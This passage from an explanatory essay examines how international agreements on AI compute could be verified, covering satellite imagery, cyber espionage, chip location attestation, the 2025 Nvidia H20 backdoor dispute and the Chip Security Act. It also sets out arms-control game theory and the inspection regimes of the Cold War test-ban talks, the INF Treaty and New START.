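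Measurements taken inside the building provide better evidence. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data on power, network traffic, memory and processor activity. But the operator has to supply most of this data, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who is trying to disguise the training.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that unilateral monitoring, which needs no cooperation from the watched state, is of limited use for checking rules about computation. The main reason is that general-purpose chips can do many jobs, so an outsider who knows a data center's size and hardware still does not know what it is used for. A missile silo has one use, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union could limit nuclear weapons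 for years with unilateral monitoring alone, adding inspectors only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

A data center's size would reveal more if very large models had to be trained at a single site, because a state that paid for an enormous data center would then presumably be planning an enormous model. Harack and colleagues assume instead that developers can split a training run among many sites with little loss of efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but the technology is moving in that direction. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, across continents over ordinary internet connections.

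Satellites would still be useful for checking declarations. If a treaty required states to list their large data centers, a state would struggle to hide one it had left off. Harack and colleagues give unilateral monitoring this supporting role, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellite images as one method among several. But sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

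Satellite observation of data centers meets the conditions in the argument well. It is legally no different from other photography from orbit, the United States and China both have satellites, and neither can easily stop companies around the world from selling pictures. Each country learns roughly how fast the other is building, but the roofs hide what matters most, as factory roofs did from satellites in the 1960s. States will probably go on tolerating this monitoring, largely because it can't show what is under the roofs.

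### Cyber espionage

Hacking could show whether spying by satellite is acceptable because it needs no crew. An intruder in a developer's network might read its training logs, code and internal messages without anyone crossing a border. If the lack of a crew were the reason, states would object to hacking no more than they object to satellites.

States live with a great deal of cyber intrusion. Harack and colleagues call cyber attacks ubiquitous and explain that the victim often cannot identify the attacker, which makes a threat of punishment hard to believe. But this is not tacit acceptance, because many victims know too little to react, and those that discover an intruder try to shut it out. Repairing the flaw that let the intruder in is a form of resistance, even if the victim never protests. According to Sinha, the essay in which Amodei proposes coordination with China also calls for tighter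 security.

A spy who steals a model's weights also gets the model itself, whereas a photograph of a missile gives only knowledge of it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. The weights of the leading openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief therefore avoids the cost of the training run, and no later agreement can reliably undo the theft, because a state that promised to delete its copy could not reliably prove that it had.

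Stolen code could be just as valuable. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett collects. A state with fewer chips could get much more out of them if it stole its rival's methods.

A spy could read only the records needed to check a treaty and leave the weights alone. The target could not count on such restraint, because an intruder who can read a training log may also be able to copy the model or sabotage the run. Soviet leaders distrusted foreign cameras after 1941 for a similar reason.

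Hacking would be a poor way to check an agreement even if states tolerated it. Harack and colleagues note that access can disappear when the target improves its security, and that one side may see much more than the other. A state that discovers a violation may also be unable to say so without revealing how it found out. A treaty could not sensibly protect hacking as SALT protected satellites, because a promise not to interfere with a rival's intrusions would oblige a state to leave its computers open in ways that criminals or other governments could also use.

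Hacking shares some of the conditions that helped satellite surveillance gain acceptance. Many states do it, none can fully prevent it, and governments can usually avoid discussing it. But a successful intrusion can expose secrets that satellites leave hidden, and the state with the better models has more to lose than to gain. States tolerate some hacking because they cannot stop all of it, and that tolerance is a weak basis for inspection.

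### Reports from chips

A chip that reported on itself could supply information continuously without a visit or a theft. The simplest thing for it to report is its location, which it can do by signing replies to a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The delay shows how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the landmark.

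Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and a server in neighboring Singapore sends a request to the chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server, which rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the operator may have delayed the signal. A chip can therefore seem farther away than it is but not nearer, unless someone has stolen its key. The check can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot locate one that has stopped replying.

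Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Location checks depend on attestation, since the server must identify which chip is replying. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, carries a valid signature. It can then issue a signed report, which another processor verifies, so that an outsider can confirm that a genuine chip is running approved firmware.

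Showing that a training run stayed below a legal limit is much harder. When Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, the protected mode that would support such a claim could not yet cover a job spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Its designers also did not build it to withstand an owner who physically attacks the chip.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones below run from observation at a distance to control.

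| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Detect large sites | Deployable now, for coarse detection |
| Location checks in software | Confirm that a chip is near a given server | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a hostile state | Prove what a chip is or has run | Requires research and development |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations it performs | Requires research and development |
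| Remote disablement | Slow or stop a chip whose license lapses | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Approval by several governments | Block a training run until the required parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. Metering could take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

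### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 AI chip in China. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control it. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also said American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. In Xinhua's account, the regulator did not identify a particular flaw in the H20.

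Nvidia denied the charge, saying in a statement quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* that its chips had no back doors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The company had no easy way to prove this. Harack and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot readily scrutinize how an advanced chip is designed and made, and that techniques for examining its entire structure would destroy it. A clean result would therefore apply only to the destroyed chip.

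Two American proposals had worried the regulator. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July a White House plan called for the government to explore location checks. The bill is meant to catch chips that are sold legally abroad and then smuggled to China. It would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and notify the US government if they suspect prohibited users have them.

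According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), chipmakers could meet the requirement through site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply.

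In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. In November, a criminal investigation into one of Nvidia's customers over suspected smuggling to China had increased support for it. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, again urged Congress to pass the bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Nvidia had already announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking technology, according to The Standard's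 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them. Foster plans a further proposal in 2027 to require every advanced processor to verify a license before it connects. That would come close to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator complained about in 2025.

China objected to the H20 chip even though it had no crew and would have entered the country as an ordinary import. The Soviet Union had also protested against unmanned camera balloons, but those had entered its airspace without permission. The H20 involved no such intrusion, so China's objection must have had another source.

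The most likely one is the chip's position and what it might be able to do there. A satellite observes from space, which no state owns, whereas a chip sits inside the building it would report on. A reconnaissance satellite could photograph a Soviet missile but could not switch it off, while a chip that accepts commands from abroad could stop working when its owner needed it most.

Two conditions that helped satellites gain acceptance were also missing. The largest American data centers run on American-designed chips, so the tracking would be almost entirely one-way. And the United States could not keep quiet about it, because lawmakers were debating a public bill. An unannounced reporting function might have escaped protest for years, but it would have been the kind of back door that the regulator alleged.

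The summons is ambiguous evidence of China's attitude to monitoring, because doubts about Nvidia's security also help its Chinese competitors. China has invested heavily in its own chip industry to depend less on foreign suppliers. The growth of that industry also limits what American tracking could achieve. Epoch AI believes that the Horinger data center runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, which a tracking requirement for Nvidia would not cover.

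### Sovereignty and shared control

Ansari collects similar objections from well beyond China. Remote shutdown and location-based locks would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over infrastructure that other countries depend on. Some governments already worry about "AI protectionism" and American dominance, and countries with little computing hardware have little influence over how others would use such controls. According to one prominent proposal, states are likely to regard fully automatic compliance checks on their chips as a violation of sovereignty. Ansari does not think better engineering alone can remove these objections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI proposals, works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

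Some owners may object to reporting even the location of their chips. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that rely on AI chips to resist any system that tells a rival where all those chips are. Barnett warns that states may keep the chips in their military data centers out of any tracking scheme, which would leave rivals unsure how much compute those states had.

Several researchers have proposed dividing control among governments. In one version, a large training run could start only after every required party had signed it cryptographically, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. In another, chips would need operating licenses approved by all or a majority of a fixed group of governments. Nobody has built a prototype, and the proposals don't specify who would belong to the group, how it would manage the keys or what would happen if a member didn't respond.

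The voting rule would determine which members were vulnerable to a shutdown. If five governments all had to approve each license, any one of them could stop the other four from using their chips by withholding its signature. Under majority rule, blocking a license would take three governments, but a state that expected to be outvoted would still have good reason to stay out of the agreement. The group could instead let chips run unless all five agreed to stop them. Members would then have no reason to fear a shutdown, but the threat of one would not deter cheating, since a violator could veto it.

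Sharing the keys would not remove suspicion of the chip either, because a government that held one of five keys would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept a sixth. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate monitoring devices, attached to a data center's network and simple enough for rival states to build or inspect together. The host would have to agree to their installation, so this would no longer be watching from outside. Barnett expects states that do not trust the monitoring of their rivals' chips to turn to more invasive measures. They could demand to see everything the chips are running. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power.

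## Why deeper monitoring is harder to accept

"Deeper" access can mean several things, and a host may tolerate a lot of one and none of another.

### The parts of intrusiveness

Whether inspectors enter a site is a poor guide to how much they will learn, although physical entry has caused some of the loudest arguments between governments. Repeated observation can matter more, because it reveals patterns that one visit would miss. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a data center whose chips send a series of harmless-looking reports. Together, the reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are.

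Detail is how finely a measurement separates activities. A power meter gives one figure for a whole site, while a job log lists each run. More detail usually gives the inspector more assurance. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that an inspector who measures power draw and checks only the numerical precision of the declared work can set only a loose limit on hidden computation, but can tighten that limit by rerunning the work.

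How much collateral information an inspection reveals depends largely on what else the host keeps at the site. Counting the chips in a data hall that serves only online shops reveals little. If the air force rents some of the racks, the same count reveals part of the air force's computing capacity.

Some forms of access also let the inspecting party interfere, as China's regulator feared in the case of Nvidia's H20.

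Finally, hosts differ in how well they can see what the inspector takes away. A host can look through a visitor's notes and photographs, but it cannot tell what an intruder has copied, so it has to assume the worst. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, lists three factors that determine how a new technology affects arms control: how much a state can observe on its own, how easily its rival can hide, and "demonstrable control over information."

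A rough comparison of five methods shows how differently these parts combine.

| Method | Enters the site | Continuous | Detail | Collateral information | Can interfere | Host can see what is taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | No | Nearly | Low | Little | No | Roughly |
| Hacking | No | Until discovery | High | A great deal | Yes | No |
| Location reports from chips | No | Yes | Low | Where military chips are | Only if the chip also takes commands | Depends on the chip |
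| Checking that chips are off | Yes | During the shutdown | Low | Little | The host stops its own work | Yes |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes | Yes | High | A great deal | Little | Partly |

### A model of the tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits would save them the expense of an arms race. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason, because each state could prove its compliance by letting the other monitor it closely enough to detect cheating.

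Their explanation is a game between two states, in which state A wants to know whether state B is arming. In each period A either takes a costly action, such as attacking B or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, but B is already stronger. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

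The model leaves out false alarms and the cost of running inspections, and it assumes that B would arm without a deal. Its distinctive assumption is that opening up to inspection may improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen B's. For example, inspectors may recruit spies or identify targets to attack.

B has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is how much more the two states together get from the deal than they would if it collapsed. *G* is what B gains by becoming newly armed instead of being punished for cheating, and δ, which is below 1, discounts the next period. The expression in square brackets is the chance that A discovers the cheating, either because the arming succeeds or because A detects a failed attempt. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, that chance is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. Better detection raises the left side, and a larger gain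 from cheating raises the right side.

If A's satellites and spies already make τ high enough, B can stay closed. Otherwise B has to open up, and the deal must also survive the risk that either state openly breaks it. A could attack, using what it has learned, and B could expel the monitors and arm. If the values of these two options add up to more than there is to share, no offer can keep both states in the deal. Attacking is worth more to A the more it learns, so there is a maximum openness the deal can withstand as well as a minimum it needs. A deal exists only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. This is the transparency-security tradeoff. The maximum exists because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees, so B may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing forbidden to hide.

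When openness has no effect on security, the ceiling disappears and a deal is always possible in the model, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon, because B can open up until cheating is no longer worthwhile. This result assumes that arming is purely an expense, which limits how much it can reassure the many people who doubt that states would bargain over AI when it might give one of them a decisive lead. Training a large AI model also earns money, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover agreements that restrict valuable civilian activity. Daley adds that a leader that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to give its rival any warning.

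### An illustration with numbers

An example with arbitrary numbers shows how the least access the inspecting side needs and the most the inspected side will accept limit what they can agree on. Let *x* be the depth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The inspecting side wants at least a 0.6 chance of detecting a violation, and its chance is 0.2 + 0.8*x*, so *x* must be at least 0.5. The inspected side will tolerate a loss of at most 40, and its loss is 100*x*², which grows faster as access deepens, so *x* can be at most about 0.63. The two sides can agree on any depth between 0.5 and 0.63.

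Suppose the host's armed forces then move some of their work into the same data center, and the loss doubles to 200*x*². The most the host will accept falls to about 0.45, which is less than the inspecting side needs. No deal is then possible, although nobody has cheated and neither side has become more hostile.

Now suppose that observation from outside alone gives a 0.7 chance of detection. That is more than the inspecting side needs, so *x* can be 0 and nobody has to enter, as in the satellite case. The illustration simplifies the model by treating the host's fear of exploitation as a fixed loss, but in the model the danger depends on what the inspecting state would gain by attacking.

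### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a floor and a ceiling of this kind when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. A small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. In ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an American participant explains that on-site inspection was for a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph". Soviet officials thought the inspectors would look at more than that.

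According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, while the American figure was 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The United States lowered its figure to 10 and then, in February 1963, to seven a year. By then the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three.

Daley argues that both sides' figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Seismology could inform those judgments but not settle them. An American background paper from about 1960, *Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had nonetheless rejected any quota "based on a purely political decision". In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that recent advances in detection made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, while Washington still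 maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

Access also depended on what inspectors could do on each visit. Seven visits to a small area under heavy escort might reveal less than three with freedom to search. At talks on January 22, 1963, the American side said two or three inspections were too few, but it also wanted to know how inspections would work before it agreed to a quota, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*.

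In April the American and British ambassadors took a new offer to Khrushchev, who had just hinted that he might withdraw even his own. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, put the new offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The American and Soviet governments also seem to have disagreed about what the Americans had said earlier. A note to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows Washington preparing its ambassador to deny that it had ever meant to suggest it would accept only two to four.

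In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed focusing inspections on the Kurile Islands and the Kamchatka peninsula, two remote places where about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened. The Kuriles had no important military installations, and the United States could draw the inspection zone on Kamchatka to avoid a missile impact area and, if necessary, a naval base. Inspectors could therefore check most of the suspicious signals while seeing little of military importance.

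Wiesner recommended a quota of 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union, with a separate 10 for the Kuriles. No year could include more than four from the first quota or three from the second. Khrushchev would have kept his average of three a year for the country as a whole, and the Americans could have made seven inspections in the year they were most suspicious. In the illustration's terms, Wiesner wanted to reduce the loss from each visit so that both sides could accept more of them.

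The two sides did not agree on a number, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty later that year did not cover underground tests. But fear of spying may not have been the only reason. Wiesner could not tell whether Khrushchev wanted a ban at all, was bargaining hard, or could not accept more than three because of domestic politics.

### Evidence from other negotiations

Coe and Vaynman find the same tradeoff in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Proving the suspension would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programs. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such places. The Special Security Office also guarded Saddam, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him,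 and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were, and that France might then doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany.

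In the early 1980s, during the Cold War, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such visits at their own plants either. In 1987 the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which covered the same weapons, after agreeing to narrower inspections that protected unrelated secrets.

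These three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the tradeoff did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman relied largely on officials' beliefs to judge how severe the tradeoff was, and officials can exaggerate. Before the INF Treaty, for example, Soviet political leaders came to think their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the tradeoff is harder to support, because nobody can know whether Washington would have accepted even a thorough inspection.

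They also compare a proposed freeze on missiles, which failed in 1964, with the SALT agreements of 1972. They think satellites had improved enough by then to make inspectors unnecessary. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues instead that Soviet long-range missiles had become easy to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and left from well-known launch sites. Both changes probably helped. The difference matters for AI because a state can improve its own sensors but depends on its rival to build things that are easier to recognize.

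### Where AI data centers fall

Vaynman and Volpe turn that idea into a theory with two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. When the two are hard to tell apart, an inspector needs more information to detect cheating. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When they use it for many things, an inspector who checks one use is likely to learn about others.

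| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

They apply the scales to 24 technologies, some of which moved between categories, for a total of 29 episodes. Five of these fall in the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone". Only biological weapons produced an agreement there, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. Space technology moved into the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and American officials concluded in 1984 that inspections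 to distinguish the two uses would expose too much about their own systems.

Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone, and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. An AI data center mostly fits the dead zone description. The building is easy to recognize, but Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, concludes that the arms control methods of counting and capping do not suit AI, because it is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons.

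This placement may not be final. Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely improve weapons, because they judged that states gain little from restraining them. Their cases therefore contain no close precedent for a limit on AI chips, and their forecast for AI is an extrapolation.

How much an inspector needs to know also depends on what an agreement limits. If it covered every training run above a certain size, an inspector would not need to know whether a run was military. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles so that nobody had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. That ban would have meant giving up civilian vehicles such as tractors. For AI, a size limit would restrict commercial developers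 as well as armies, and inspectors would still have to tell a large training run from other heavy uses of the same chips.

Coe and Vaynman's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that pre-training would be the easiest stage of AI development to check. Making the material for a bomb takes large plants and a long time, but turning that material into a weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases. A ban on building the weapon would therefore need more intrusive inspections than a ban on making the material. Pre-training a frontier model resembles making the material, since it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Adapting a finished model for military use is closer to building the weapon, and an inspector would have to search far more places to find it.

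States could also keep AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, so that close monitoring would reveal fewer unrelated secrets. Separating the sites would not make the technology itself less integrated, because the models trained there would still have military and commercial uses.

Daley says that frontier compute sits "uneasily between" fixed missiles and biotechnology. That seems right for the hardware, but the finished models are closer to biotechnology. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do rather than what they possess. This would require less access, but states could respond only after the harm had occurred.

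### When better analysis makes monitoring less welcome

Daley argues that better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach, even though an inspector who can learn more from the same data might need less access. The argument concerns a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed amount of compute and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not cap development. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint secretariat would check them and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

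Software that finds an undeclared run in such records can also reveal facts unrelated to compliance. An analyst who combined a few approved reports with satellite pictures and data on hiring, publications and chip shipments might learn when a rival's next model was due or how fast the rival could mobilize its computers. The host also has to consider future software, because the inspecting side can store the data and analyze it again years later.

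Daley warns that familiar problems can make one another worse. A host that fears these inferences restricts the data, which leaves the other side less sure that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid.

The debate over a nuclear test ban offers a precedent. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban.

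In the earlier illustration, better analysis can either widen the range for a deal or eliminate it. Suppose it raises the chance of detection to 0.2 + *x*, so that the inspecting side needs a depth of only 0.4. If the host's loss stays at 100*x*², the range widens. If the loss doubles, a narrow range remains, from 0.4 to about 0.45. If it triples, the host will accept no more than about 0.37, so no deal is possible. Domestic politics can also rule out a deal without any change in technology. With the original numbers, if the required chance of detection rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the minimum depth rises to 0.75, well above what the host will accept.

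Daley does not measure which effect is larger, and Coe and Vaynman expect advances in sensing to help arms control by reducing the need for inspectors. The two views are compatible if the data come from different places. Better analysis of satellite pictures helps the watching state without requiring anything from the host, but better analysis of records from inside a data center also increases what the host gives away. An AI agreement would depend heavily on these internal records, where Daley's concern is strongest. Designs that reveal only whether the host is complying might ease that concern, but Daley considers their effectiveness against a determined state a conjecture.

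### The gains from proving compliance

Inspection can also benefit the inspected party if it is keeping its promises and wants others to know. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would steal industrial secrets. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they recognized that Moscow would have less reason to attack if inspections let it confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. The security risk was modest, because a civilian nuclear plant revealed little about the rest of the country's defenses.

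A host may welcome deeper access if it benefits from proving its compliance, and Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this. In the model, State B opens up because it expects better terms in return. In the illustration, suppose the loss has doubled to 200*x*² and no deal is possible. If proof of compliance is worth 30 to the host, it will tolerate a loss of 70 instead of 40, so the limit on *x* rises to about 0.59 and a deal becomes possible again. A company may make a similar calculation if proof that its safeguards work would win it cautious customers.

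The host benefits only if the other side believes the proof and gives something in return. The prospect of that benefit also puts pressure on anyone who refuses. A host may refuse in order to protect other secrets in the same building, but its refusal can seem like a sign that it is breaking the rules. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, even though some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might also be protecting itself. After the invasion, American investigators searched the country and found none of the suspected weapons programs still running.

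## What states have accepted from inspectors on the ground

Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, but most other governments that have let foreign inspectors in since the 1980s did so by choice. Some agreed to very deep access, while others rejected or abandoned arrangements that required less access.

### Missile plants under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. Under the text in the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each could also check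 the other's initial declarations on site and watch the missiles being destroyed.

Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch a plant at Magna, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, which had been off limits to foreigners. The exchange was uneven, because Magna had formerly made motors for a banned American missile, whereas Votkinsk was still assembling a long-range missile that the treaty did not limit but that resembled part of the banned SS-20.

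The monitors stayed outside the fence. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, they could weigh and measure any vehicle that left the plant. If the host declared that a vehicle held a large missile, the monitors could also scan the missile's canister. Eight times a year they could look inside an open canister with the missile still in it.

For a short-notice inspection, a team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport and, after landing, named the site it wanted to inspect. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. The team had 24 hours to search any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item, and could only measure smaller ones from outside. The host's escorts examined the team's equipment at the airport and accompanied the team everywhere. The escorts also took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant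 cameras, and each side kept a print.

The size rule protected many secrets and barely weakened the inspection, because a missile does not fit in a small space. Inspectors looking for copied model weights could not use such a rule, because the weights fit on a portable drive. Racks of AI chips are more like missiles, since they are harder to hide in small spaces.

The treaty also made satellites more useful. For up to three years, either side could ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs over its long-range mobile missiles at a chosen base. The host had to do so within six hours and leave the missiles on display until 12 hours after the request.

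The Soviet Union had resisted inspections like these for decades. It accepted them in principle in October 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before, met President Reagan in Reykjavik. The inspections ended in 2001 after their full 13 years. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate to catch the violation, mainly because of remote sensors.

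### Counting warheads under New START

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons and allowed up to 28 a year. New START replaced it in 2011 and combined its many types of inspection into two broader ones. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* lists a limit for each side of ten inspections of one type and eight of the other.

The ten inspections were for bases with missiles or bombers ready for use. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The host opened the missile's front end but draped the warheads in a soft cover, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. Because the inspectors chose after hearing the declaration, the host risked being caught if it gave a false figure for any missile at the base.

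The negotiators even agreed on what inspectors could carry in their luggage, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 and Russia 12.

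The Soviet Union had accepted a permanent watch at the Votkinsk missile plant. The Bush administration agreed to end it, and when the next administration tried to restore it, Russia refused. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. Russia's refusal suggests that access can be hard to recover after it lapses.

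Russia refused inspections from 2022, which gives a rare indication of how much inspectors add to satellite monitoring. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. Inspections would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it. Remote sensors might therefore be enough to verify a limit that matters only if a state exceeds it by a wide margin.

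The United States had also stopped sending Russia data in March 2023 and notifications in June, as countermeasures. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026). *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In November there was still no successor. Trump wanted China to join a new treaty, and China was reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

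### Nuclear safeguards and their compromises

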